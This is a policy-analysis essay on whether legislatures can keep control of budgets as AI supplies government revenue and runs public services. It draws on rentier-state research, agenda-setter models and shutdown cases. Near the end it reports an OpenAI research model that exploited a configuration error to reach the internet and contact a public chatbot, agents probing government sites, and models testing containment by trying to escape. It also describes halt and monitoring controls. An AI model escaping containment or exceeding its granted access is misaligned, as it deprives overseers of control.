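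People can resist a loss of control before it happens, because they act on what they expect. For example, depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of extremely powerful AI becomes strong enough to redirect how AI develops. Similarly, a forecast that legislatures will lose control of spending could lead them to act and prevent the loss. Congress acted to protect its control when it ended the coercive deficiency, although it was responding to losses it had already suffered. Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be global, because institutions in the European Union, China and the United States differ so much that AI will spread through them at different speeds and in different ways.

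Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but, as Jedlička notes, they assume that security forces equipped with AI would hold it off. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, offers a simpler reason why resistance might fail. He thinks ordinary people have influence roughly to the extent that they can respond to being ignored, whether by voting, striking, rebelling or not being there to do the work. Withholding their work will stop giving them influence once the people in charge no longer need it.

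The screenwriters' strike worked because studios needed people to write scripts, and it would have cost the studios much less if AI could have written them. Similarly, officials who refuse to process an illegal payment and households that stage a tax revolt would have much less leverage if AI could do the officials' work and produce the government's revenue. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective before a government depends on AI, when the case for resisting still rests mostly on forecasts.

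Jedlička concedes that a government that suppresses a revolt may come out stronger and delay change for decades. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out, and he sees no guarantee that societies will correct themselves when facing AI smarter than they are. His critique gives reason to think that a smooth, unopposed loss of human control is less likely. It gives less reason to expect that a legislature will control the budget after the conflict, since revolutions and crackdowns have often left the winners in control of spending.

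### Five questions on which the two sides part

Much of this dispute is about AI and power in general, and the participants rarely discuss budgets. The dispute over spending depends on five narrower questions.

- Accountability: does a government that lives on AI income still answer to its citizens? Anyone who expects control to survive has to show that elections, property or protest can replace the influence that taxpayers and workers have now.
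- Refusal: can a legislature afford to withhold money or compute? Even perfectly obedient AI doesn't settle this, because hospitals and power grids may depend on the systems that the legislature wants to shut off.
- Preparation: who decides when AI drafts the budget? Davidson would expect good advice to make legislators more powerful.
- Execution: does the money go where the vote sent it? AI could follow an appropriation more exactly than officials do, provided that it doesn't bend the law for a president or a ministry.
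- Independent income: can AI systems, and AI enforcers above all, obtain money, compute or energy that no legislature granted? If they can, they may be able to outlast a refusal, as Charles I did for eleven years.

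## Does a government funded by AI still answer to its people?

In the 1690s Parliament had a say over spending because the Crown needed taxpayers' money. If AI companies came to supply most of a government's revenue, ordinary citizens would, by the same reasoning, lose their say. Oil states are the closest thing to a test, because much of their revenue comes from an industry that employs few people. Political scientists have studied them for more than fifty years and still disagree about whether oil makes governments less accountable.

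### How oil money might free a government from its citizens

The modern idea of the rentier state goes back to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. The essay was mostly about economic development, but Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that Mahdavy ended it by observing that a state able to grow without taxing its citizens becomes independent of them, and can afford to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation".

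When oil funds a government, people who pay little or no tax may have less reason to ask how it spends its money, so they demand less. The government can also spend oil money on jobs, subsidies and police to win over or suppress the people who do make demands. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, adds that a rich government may also prevent independent businesses and associations from forming, which leaves its critics without institutions through which to organise.

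Case studies support parts of this. Ross cites research on Kuwait and Qatar, where the discovery of oil made rulers less accountable to the merchants, and on Jordan, where a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad increased pressure for representation in the 1980s. But he also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they used the money. Heavy taxes there produced revolts, but not pressure for democracy.

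### What comparisons between countries show

Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 with this equation:

$$\text{Regime}_{t}=a+b_1\text{Oil}_{t-5}+b_2\text{Minerals}_{t-5}+b_3\log\text{Income}_{t-5}+b_4\text{Islam}+b_5\text{OECD}+b_6\text{Regime}_{t-5}+\text{year effects}$$

*Regime* is a country's score from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and *Oil* is its fuel exports as a percentage of GDP. The other terms account for mineral exports, income per head, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, how democratic the country was five years earlier, and events that affected every country in a given year. Ross estimates *b*₁ at about −0.035. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports came to about 45 percent of GDP, would score about 1.5 points lower because of its oil.

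Ross then tried to find out why oil had this effect. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes, profits and capital gains were more democratic, by about 0.2 points for every ten percentage points of revenue. Adding this tax share to the equation shrank the effect of oil by only 17 percent, so low taxation seems to explain a fairly small part of that effect. Adding military spending shrank it by 6 percent. The tax effect also disappeared when Ross looked two or three years ahead instead of one, which suggests that people respond to a new tax quickly or not at all.

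The tax measure counts taxes on company profits together with taxes on wages, so a government funded entirely by taxes on a few AI companies would get the same score as one that taxed every worker. Ross's result therefore can't show whether it matters who pays the tax.

A more general problem is that oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil. Comparing each country only with itself at other times removes the effect of any lasting differences between countries. Ross reports in a footnote that oil is no longer statistically significant when he does this. Haber and Menaldo (2011) relied mainly on such comparisons in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, using some data that go back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and many of their estimates suggested a slight benefit for democracy.

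Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data. They agreed with Haber and Menaldo about the period before the 1970s, but pointed out that it contains little relevant evidence. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and only four did in 1949. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate of countries that produced more than $500 of oil per person. The difference remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country with itself over time.

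They think ownership explains the change. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and the money began to reach the rulers. The timing fits this explanation well, but oil prices also jumped in the 1970s, so it is hard to separate the effect of ownership from the effect of higher prices.

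Smith and Waldner accept that oil affects politics but doubt that its effect is the same everywhere. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic and those in Africa and Southeast Asia have had mixed records. Mexico and Indonesia both democratised while they were major producers, and oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Smith and Waldner find the oil curse almost entirely among the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They also argue that the small states on its eastern shore distort the results through survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. When they correct for this, they no longer find a curse. Ross's own figures partly support this conclusion, since allowing for the Arabian Peninsula separately cut his estimate of oil's effect by about 60 percent.

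The best-supported form of the theory is that oil helps existing autocracies last, which is how *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) summarises the research. There are exceptions, such as the Shah of Iran, who had plenty of oil money but no alliance with any independent social class, and fell in 1979. The theory gives some reason to expect that AI revenue would strengthen an autocratic government. It is much less informative about whether a windfall would make an established democracy stop answering to its voters.

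### What Norway does and does not show

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It was a democracy long before it found oil, and its elections still decide who governs, even though it has since taken large sums from oil. Norway's experience shows that resource income on this scale doesn't have to make a government unaccountable, at least where voters, courts and parties are already well established. The United States and Canada also stayed democratic while resource wealth helped them industrialise.

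But Norway has never come close to relying on oil alone. Its fuel exports were about 13 percent of GDP in 1995, against 34 percent in Saudi Arabia and 46 percent in Kuwait. Of the fifteen countries Ross lists as more reliant on oil, only Venezuela had a long record of democracy. Most of the Norwegian government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff its offices and pay taxes on what they earn and buy.

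Norway isn't much of a counterexample to Ross either. His estimate implies that oil exports of this size would lower a country's score by about half a point on the ten-point scale, and the extra income would offset part of that. He also calculates that a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of twenty million people by 0.93 points if its income were $800 a head, but by only 0.16 points at $8,000 a head. The drop is smaller in the richer country mostly because the same field is a smaller share of its economy, so the calculation offers little reassurance about a rich country in which one industry supplies most of the income, as some people expect AI to do.

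### Do people who pay tax watch the government more closely?

Comparing oil states with other countries can't show whether taxation itself leads people to demand more from a government, because the countries differ in so many other ways. Several researchers have therefore run experiments.

The largest test with real taxes was in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government sent collectors door to door to register property owners and ask for a property tax that almost nobody had paid before. It chose at random which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods they would visit. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* found that the share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points, or 31 percent, more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of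 the government. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income. The effect showed no sign of fading over the roughly eight months before Weigel measured it.

People registered as taxpayers were more likely to take part, but those who paid the tax were no more likely to do so than neighbours who didn't. Weigel thinks the best explanation is bargaining, in which citizens who are asked for money can withhold it until they get better government. One resident complained about erosion that the government had ignored and asked, "so why should we pay?" Bargaining can't be the whole explanation, because some people came to the meetings after they had already paid and had nothing left to withhold.

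Martin (2016), in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, proposes that taxation also makes people angrier about misused money. Most people mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size. Suppose a government has $10 to spend on each citizen and steals $4 of it. If the money came from foreign aid, citizens get $6 of services that cost them nothing, which is less than they could have had but still a gain. If it came from their taxes, they paid $10 and got $6 back, so they are $4 worse off. Martin assumes that a citizen will punish the government when

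$$\beta\,\Delta u > c$$

Here Δ*u* is the satisfaction the citizen loses to the theft, *β* is how much the citizen cares about punishing it, and *c* is the burden of punishing it. Taxation raises Δ*u* even when the same sum is stolen.

To test this, Martin had residents of Kampala, Uganda, play a game in which a "leader" divided a fund and a "citizen" could pay to punish the leader. In some rounds the fund was a gift, and in others it came from a tax on the citizen. Taxation made citizens 12 or 13 percent more willing to punish the leader, and 30 percent more willing in the groups with the most experience of paying tax. Martin also mentions a real case from 2012, when investigators found that almost $20 million of foreign aid had vanished from the Ugandan prime minister's office and the public hardly reacted. That same year, market traders in the town of Lira, who paid fees to the council,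 dumped rubbish outside City Hall until the council resumed collecting it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the smell of the rubbish gave the traders another reason to protest.

Other results are weaker. In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) studied 1,863 people in a resource-rich district of Indonesia. Some paid a simulated tax and heard how much of the district's revenue came from taxes, while others heard how much came from windfalls. The taxed group was more willing to monitor the government and less supportive of the incumbent, but showed little sign of becoming more politically active.

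In identical experiments in Ghana and Uganda, *Taxation without Representation?* (2017) found that about half the participants were willing to sign petitions and give money to have government revenue scrutinised, and that they were as willing to do so for oil and aid as for taxes. The published version, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes*, suggests two reasons. People may not notice value-added taxes, because these are hidden in prices, and they may feel that all public money belongs to them. Separate evidence supports both. de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, in *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, report that governments that rely on indirect taxes are less accountable than those that rely on direct ones. *Owning It*, which draws on further experiments in the same two countries, shows that people demand more of a government when they feel more strongly that its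 money is theirs.

People may well keep watching a government funded by AI if they regard the revenue as their own. They would probably watch it less if the money came from a few corporate tax payments they never saw. But most of these experiments took place in poor countries with weak governments, and they measured what citizens did, not whether the government met their demands. The tax in Kananga was enough to make people speak up, but it brought in just under 5 percent of the province's revenue, which a government could easily have done without if they had refused to pay.

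### How much AI revenue governments have now

AI has begun to affect government budgets, mostly through ordinary taxes. The US figures below come from *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom* (Marsden, 4 December 2026).

| State | Sum | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| California | $53 billion more over three years than the 2025 budget assumed | Mainly capital gains and high pay |
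| New York | $8.1 billion more this fiscal year than previously forecast | Income tax, helped by Wall Street profits |
| Minnesota | $5.7 billion balance forecast for 2028–29 | Corporate profits and capital gains are important drivers |
| Virginia | Up to $600 million a year for general spending | A tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity |
| North Carolina | $21.4 million in fiscal 2027 | Sales tax on data centres' electricity |

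These sums measure different things. California's figure is the change in a forecast, calculated by Republican staff in the state senate, and not all of it is due to AI. Mergers and heavy trading also account for a lot of New York's gain. Minnesota's balance includes $5 billion carried over from the current budget, although officials there credit AI-related investment with most of the improvement in the economic outlook.

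Still, the states get far more from people who have grown richer through AI than from taxing the machines. California gains about $18 billion a year this way, thirty times the most that Virginia can put into general spending from its electricity tax, even though that tax covers data centres of every kind. The money comes from a small group of shareholders and well-paid employees, who can vote, move away or complain to their representatives. If influence over government goes to whoever supplies its revenue, the boom so far should be giving more influence to wealthy investors than to AI systems.

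The money is also unreliable. California still expects deficits and could lose much of its gain if technology shares fell. Minnesota expects to spend $1.8 billion more than it takes in by 2030–31.

South Korea earns its windfall by making the chips that AI runs on. Its government plans to spend more than 800 trillion won in 2027, over 10 percent more than this year's 729.9 trillion, and to draw on higher tax revenue from the semiconductor boom, according to *AI, new growth engines, youth welfare, regions to receive big boost* (Jun, 2026). Some of the budget would go back to the industry through a special semiconductor account and new capital for the state power and water companies, which will supply AI data centres. Some would go to families, including up to 1.2 million won a year for each child. South Korean voters can still remove their government. A rentier-state theorist might see the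 payments to families as a way of buying support, but elected governments spend windfalls on popular programmes too.

None of these governments is close to relying mainly on AI for its revenue. Their windfalls come from chip sales, data centre construction and rising share prices, while most people still earn wages and pay tax on them. These cases show that large sums from AI can pass through a budget quickly, but not how a government would behave if it no longer needed its workers' taxes.

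### What happens to the tax base when labour's share falls

A government will not necessarily grow richer as AI makes the economy more productive. American companies' pre-tax earnings grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30 percent, in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch* (2026). But most European countries tax wages more heavily than profits and other income from capital, so they lose revenue whenever a given amount of income moves from workers to owners.

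Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimate how much this matters for the European Union. They start from the government's deficit before interest payments:

$$b=s_E-\tau_L s_L-\tau_K(1-s_L)-\tau_c(1-s_E)-\tilde{\tau}$$

Every term is a share of value added, which is roughly GDP. Spending on public services is *s*ₑ, and labour's share of income is *s*_L. The tax rates on labour, capital and private consumption are *τ*_L, *τ*_K and *τ*_c, and the last term covers all other taxes minus benefits and other spending. If labour's share falls by one percentage point and nothing else changes, the deficit grows by *τ*_L − *τ*_K percentage points. For example, with a 40 percent tax on labour and a 20 percent tax on capital, a five-point fall in labour's share would add one percent of GDP to the deficit.

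In the paper's main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the market economy and 2.5 percent in public services. Output grows by 12 percent, but tax revenue grows more slowly. If public services keep up with what people want as they get richer, the deficit grows by nearly 1 percent of value added, almost entirely because of the weaker tax base. If governments held services at their present level, the deficit would shrink by 1.5 percent. They could also keep the deficit unchanged by letting services grow by 7.3 percent, rather than the 11.3 percent that people would want.

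This is a modest amount of automation, and wages rise in the main version of the model, so it describes the next stage better than a world in which AI does nearly all the work. But it suggests that these European governments would not become rentier states. They would be short of money and still need their taxpayers, unlike a Gulf monarchy, which has more money than it needs and can leave its people untaxed. Going by the history of the English Crown, such a government is easier to control when it needs its taxpayers' money.

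How a government closes the gap would reveal something about whom it answers to. Bastani and colleagues note that if benefits rise only with prices or wages, they shrink as a share of the economy, by more than enough to offset the pressure from services. A government that feared its voters would find it hard to let benefits fall behind growth for long, but one that no longer feared them might find this the easiest way to close the gap. Benefits would matter even more if most people lived on them. In the optimal-tax models of Korinek and Lockwood (2026), as Bastani and colleagues describe them, the government's income goes to payments to households. Neither kind of model includes elections, so neither can predict which choice a government would make.

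The other way to close the gap is to tax capital more. If governments did this while labour's share kept falling, they would gradually depend more on the owners of AI for revenue. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that this would remove governments' reason to look after citizens. The evidence from oil is relevant to that prediction only as far as AI resembles oil.

### Where AI differs from oil

Private companies own most of today's leading AI systems. AI is therefore more like oil before the 1970s, when the oil companies kept the money and a great deal of bargaining power, than like oil afterwards. If Andersen and Ross are right, a resource does most harm to democracy once the government itself receives the profits. Governments that nationalised AI companies, or took large shares of their profits, would then run more risk of becoming rentier states than governments that left the companies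 alone. But a government that left them alone could be weak in relation to the companies without being any more accountable to its citizens.

Many countries will have no leading AI company to tax. Bastani and colleagues find that if foreigners own the capital, the public finances can worsen even when services stay at their present level, because income paid abroad escapes the consumption tax and may also escape the tax on capital. These countries would lose wage taxes without gaining revenue from AI companies, so their governments would depend more on their citizens' money when citizens might have less of it.

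AI is also easier to move than an oil field. Wisconsin could give up $1.5 billion in sales tax between 2024 and 2028 to attract data centres, according to a state estimate that Marsden cites. A government that has to compete like this can't easily collect the surpluses that allow Gulf rulers to do without taxes. However, the competition may be easing. Maine and Nebraska have repealed their tax breaks, and Arizona, Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio have moved to pause or restrict new ones. Governments may be able to tax existing data centres more heavily than planned ones because companies can't move a finished building to another state, although they can still easily move profits and software.

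The strongest reason for optimism is that many of the countries where AI revenue will arrive are already democracies. Their voters already have the right to remove a government, which people in most oil states had to win, so they only need to keep it. They can also use it while the government still needs their taxes and work. Judging by the evidence from oil, a windfall alone probably wouldn't take that right away.

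But AI could also weaken workers' bargaining power, which oil left intact in Norway and North America. Ross describes a theory that democracy develops as jobs become more specialised, because workers gain some bargaining power from skills that the people in charge can't easily replace. Norwegians kept such jobs after the oil arrived. AI might bring in the revenue and replace the specialised workers at the same time, and no oil-rich democracy has experienced both.

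## Can the people who hold the budget afford to refuse?

A legislature can answer to its voters and still be unable to use its strongest power over spending, the right to refuse money, because it can't accept the consequences of refusing. Parliament had this problem whenever it had an army in the field. A legislature that relied on AI systems to run hospitals, earn tax revenue and police other AI systems could have it every year.

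Cox's formula for the strength of Parliament's threat measures how much the Crown would lose if Parliament refused, but not how much Parliament would lose. A well-known model of local budget votes covers the losses of those who refuse.

### One offer and a bad alternative

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, describe a public body, such as a school board, that proposes a budget to voters who can only accept or reject it. They call this body the agenda setter and assume that it wants to spend as much as it can, perhaps because the people who run schools sincerely believe in them. The setter knows what the voters want and makes a single offer. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a level called the reversion point, which the law fixes in advance and the setter can't change.

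Romer and Rosenthal thought that something similar might happen in legislatures, although legislators can also trade votes and write alternatives. Suppose a legislature wants a budget of 100 and dislikes a unit too much exactly as it dislikes a unit too little. If the reversion point is *r*, it will accept a budget *x* when

$$|x-100|\le|r-100|$$

For any reversion point *r* below 100, the largest budget that passes is 200 − *r*, so a proposer that wants more will ask for that amount.

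| Reversion point | Largest budget the legislature accepts | Its loss, whether it accepts or refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 80 | 120 | 20 |
| 20 | 180 | 80 |
| 0 | 200 | 100 |

With a reversion point of 20, the legislature approves nearly twice the budget it wants and is no better off than if it had refused. A high reversion point doesn't help either. At 130, no larger budget can pass, but the proposer can let its offer fail and keep the 130. The legislature gets the budget it wants only if the reversion point is already close to that budget.

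A stronger formal right to refuse can therefore mean weaker control. Romer and Rosenthal show that most voters may be better off if the setter can raise some tax without asking them, because the setter can then no longer threaten them with no service at all. They applied this to a bill then before Congress that would have required federal programmes to be reauthorised and justified from zero at least every five years. For programmes that most members wanted to keep, they expected the threat of a zero budget to help the agencies, and thought a default above zero would control spending better.

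Grants that lapse every year strengthen a legislature that can write its own budget, but they may weaken one that can't. Parliament gained power in the 1690s by letting its grants lapse quickly, because it decided how much to grant and for how long. William needed the money at once for his war, so he had to accept Parliament's terms or go without. When an agency writes the proposal, the legislature faces that choice instead.

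Oregon's school budget votes tested the model by accident. Before 1987, many districts had to ask voters for money with a reversion point at or near zero, because the law tied it to what each district had spent in 1916. From 1987 to 1990, the reversion point was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening something worse.

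A national budget is more complicated than a school levy, and its proposer can make a new proposal after each vote. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, model a setter that makes a series of proposals, each tailored to whatever the last vote left in place. The setter gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial default, even though the voters are sophisticated and the setter can't commit in advance. The result holds where there are many ways to divide the money, as there are in most budgets. If real budgeting is closer to this model than to Oregon's school levies, a good reversion point protects a legislature less than the 1978 model suggests.

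AI could also weaken a legislature's position without anyone changing the legal default. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve for a new one, even though the old bridge's condition has no bearing on how big the new one should be. A government that has let its human inspectors go is in a similar position. The law may still guarantee last year's budget for inspection, but the money buys much less if there are no trained inspectors to hire. The assumption that the setter can't affect the reversion point would then fail, because an AI system makes itself harder to replace just by doing more of the work, intentionally or not.

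### The cost of switching off an AI enforcer

A stylised example shows how quickly refusal can become expensive. The numbers are invented and describe no real economy.

An economy produces 1,000 a year, and AI produces a share *a* of it. The law lets AI systems run only while an AI enforcer supervises them, so cutting off the enforcer's funds halts a share *h* of AI output. The cost of refusal is

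$$a\times h\times 1{,}000$$

If AI produces 10 percent of output and half of that depends on the enforcer (*a* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.5), refusing to fund the enforcer reduces output by 50. If AI produces 80 percent of output, the same refusal reduces it by 400. The legislature has the same legal right to refuse in both cases, but refusing in the second case would lose eight times as much output.

Whether members should refuse depends on what they fear. Suppose they think there is a probability *p* that the enforcer no longer serves them, and that keeping it would then cost *L*. Refusal is worthwhile if

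$$p\,L>a\times h\times 1{,}000$$

Let *L* be 1,000, a whole year's output. When refusal costs 50, members should cut off the enforcer if they think it more than 5 percent likely to have gone wrong. When refusal costs 400, they should wait until they think it more than 40 percent likely. At that higher cost, members who put the chance at 30 percent would sensibly keep paying for a system they had good reason to distrust.

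Splitting the work among ten separately funded bodies, each with *h* = 0.05, cuts the cost of refusing one to 40 in the economy where AI produces 80 percent of output. Members could then act on a suspicion of just over 4 percent, provided that a single rogue body could still do damage of 1,000. If it could do only a tenth as much damage, they would again have to be 40 percent sure, although much less would be at stake. Splitting may not save money either. If each of the ten bodies makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, each could ask for about 40 more than the legislature wants to pay, for the same total of 400. Splitting helps more if the other nine can take over a refused body's work, because refusing it would then cost less than 40.

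The example assumes that the halt lasts a year and that the lost output is never recovered. A two-week halt would cost about 15 even in the economy that relies most on AI, so short refusals might remain affordable for a long time if the systems could restart cleanly. The example also assumes that people can keep doing their own work. If surgeons can't operate without AI to run the theatre and the power grid, the cost could be far above 400. Finally, the example assumes that the ten bodies are independent. If they all run on the same model or in the same data centre, or if each handles one step in a chain, a failure or stoppage at one could halt them all and return *h* to 0.5.

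### American shutdowns and what keeps running

A US government shutdown closes agencies that have no appropriation, but it does less damage than the word suggests because much of the government doesn't depend on the annual vote. Permanent law funds Social Security pensions. Soldiers, air traffic controllers and others whose work protects life or property have to keep working and get paid later. When a shutdown began in December 2018, Congress had already passed five of its twelve annual spending bills, including the one for defence.

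That shutdown lasted 35 days. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the country lost $11 billion in output and would never recover $3 billion of it. President Trump had held out for border wall money, but he reopened the government without it on the day that a shortage of air traffic controllers delayed flights at major East Coast airports. In 2025 the side that was refusing again gave way first. Senate Democrats withheld their votes for 43 days to demand an extension of health insurance subsidies. After the shutdown had disrupted food aid and the government had ordered airlines to cut flights, eight members of their caucus accepted a deal without the extension.

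The politicians gave way over small sums by national standards. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a six-week shutdown in 2025 would permanently cost about $11 billion, roughly 0.4 for every 1,000 of yearly output. In the stylised example, six weeks without one of the ten enforcers would cost 4.6, about twelve times as much. The total probably mattered less to the politicians than delayed flights and missed payments, which voters notice at once. But a halt to AI systems that millions of people use would be at least as noticeable.

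The exemptions that make a shutdown bearable can also protect the bodies that a legislature wants to restrain. During the 2025 shutdown, the Department of Homeland Security kept paying its immigration officers from multi-year funding that Congress had approved in July. A government would very likely count an AI enforcer as essential to public safety too, and the enforcer would then keep running through a lapse in funding that closed museums.

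### Loudoun County's dependence on data centres

Loudoun County, Virginia, has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres and would find it hard to refuse the revenue they bring. In February 2025 the county administrator, Tim Hemstreet, told the county's board that the industry generated 38 percent of general fund revenue, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. To replace all of it, Loudoun would have to raise its other revenue by about 61 percent. To make up for even a 10 percent fall in data centre revenue, it would have to raise its other revenue by about 6 percent. These data centres do many kinds of computing, so the figures measure dependence on the whole industry, not on AI alone.

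The county depends on this revenue more than a single year's total suggests, because it has based other decisions on it. Hemstreet said the revenue was largely why Loudoun could raise spending faster than usual while proposing its biggest tax rate cuts in at least a decade. The fiscal 2027 budget adds 234 staff positions, according to *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), a presentation by the civic group Loudoun Coalition. Data centres now account for 71 percent of the county's taxed business property. Spending by county departments has grown by an average of 10 percent a year since fiscal 2023, up from 8 percent in the five years before.

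Residents also benefit directly. Blue Ridge Leader reports that the average homeowner's bill will rise by about $141 because property values have risen, while the owner of a car assessed at $30,000 will save about $352 in car tax. The rate on data centre equipment stays at $4.15 per $100 of value through 2027. A supervisor who wanted to turn the industry away would have to explain to voters why their car tax was rising again.

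Some local politicians want less of the industry anyway. SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia* quotes state senator Russet Perry calling Loudoun and neighbouring Prince William County "overly saturated", and reports that county supervisor Laura TeKrony said Virginia should phase out the industry's sales tax exemption. In their latest budget, state legislators instead kept the incentives and added the tax on data centres' electricity. The proceeds will partly cover transit deficits in Arlington and Alexandria and shortfalls in Fairfax, according to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*. Most of the money will come from Loudoun and Prince William, so places with few data centres could now also lose revenue if the industry shrinks.

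In 2023 Loudoun also set up a reserve against the risk in data centre revenue, and the proposed budget for fiscal 2026 added $47.7 million to fill it, as Mary Scott Nabers' *Loudoun County proposes $4.7B budget for schools, infrastructure* (2025) reports. In the agenda-setter model, a reserve raises the reversion point. It gives the county time to adjust if revenue falls, but it can't replace 38 percent of the general fund every year.

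### The order that took two AI models offline

Governments can also refuse permission. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the AI company Anthropic had launched days earlier. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Restricting access by nationality was impractical, so Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone.

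The controls ended on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the change to safeguards the company had added. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who gave the formal reason as a new assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. The government refused, got a concession and then relented, which is how the power of the purse is supposed to work.

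Much of the loss fell on Anthropic, which went nearly three weeks without business from its best models. Its customers lost access to those models, but they could return to the older ones they had used the week before, which the order didn't cover. No hospital or tax office had yet had time to rebuild its work around Fable 5. A similar order against a system that had run public services for five years would have been far harder to sustain for nineteen days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls even this settlement a fragile truce.

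### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

The people who fund an AI system can also stop it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI explained the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business daily 北京商报, reports that the model was searching for information when it got through a gap in the network filtering and contacted a public chatbot. An alert went off within fifteen minutes.

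Because of the pause, OpenAI lost research time and decided to abandon a training run and start a new one. ChatGPT and the public programming interface kept working throughout, so the company still earned money from its existing products while it delayed future ones. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks but had not met the company's safety standard on unauthorised behaviour.

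OpenAI has been more specific about the effects of an earlier slowdown, which followed a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that tighter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. Engineers reviewed the paused jobs one by one and restarted each when they judged it safe, starting with safety research, so not everything was stopped for the whole period. Partial refusal like this is much less disruptive than an all-or-nothing vote, but it requires someone who knows what each job does.

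OpenAI ended the September pause after it had investigated and closed the gap. It now trains these models without live internet access, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports. The company didn't claim that its barriers were impossible to breach, and it expects to have to pause again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). So it resumed once the people in charge thought the remaining risk was worth taking, and that judgment depends on what they would lose by waiting as well as on the danger.

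OpenAI has since made stopping technically easy. Its Control Room system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and the output is also cut off automatically if Control Room becomes unavailable. In effect, the company has chosen a reversion point of zero for research models. It can do this because nobody's electricity or medical care depends on them yet.

OpenAI's plan to rely on AI for security could make future pauses harder. The company expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and teams of its models already test the barriers by trying to escape. If those models also became suspect, pausing all of them would remove some of the company's security. The company would then be under pressure to leave the security models running, even if they were the systems it most needed to examine.

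### Refusing alone

The stylised example leaves out rivals, who make refusing harder. OpenAI's leaders made this point in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post on November 30. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. It proposes common rules requiring every developer to show that its safeguards work before going past agreed limits.

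Governments reason in the same way. In September Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and meant to stay ahead. Three months earlier, his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for a few weeks, so it was willing to stop individual products but not to slow the whole industry. An agreement among rivals would reduce what each of them would lose by refusing, but each would still depend on AI to run the hospitals and power grids it had already handed over.

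### What AI systems still need from people

The best reason to think refusal will remain possible is that AI systems also depend on people. They run on chips in buildings people own, with electricity people can cut off, and companies can sell access to them only on terms the law allows. The Commerce Department made two of the most capable models in the world unavailable with just an order. Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). An AI system that can't lawfully get chips or power has no obvious way to keep running if a determined government wants it stopped.

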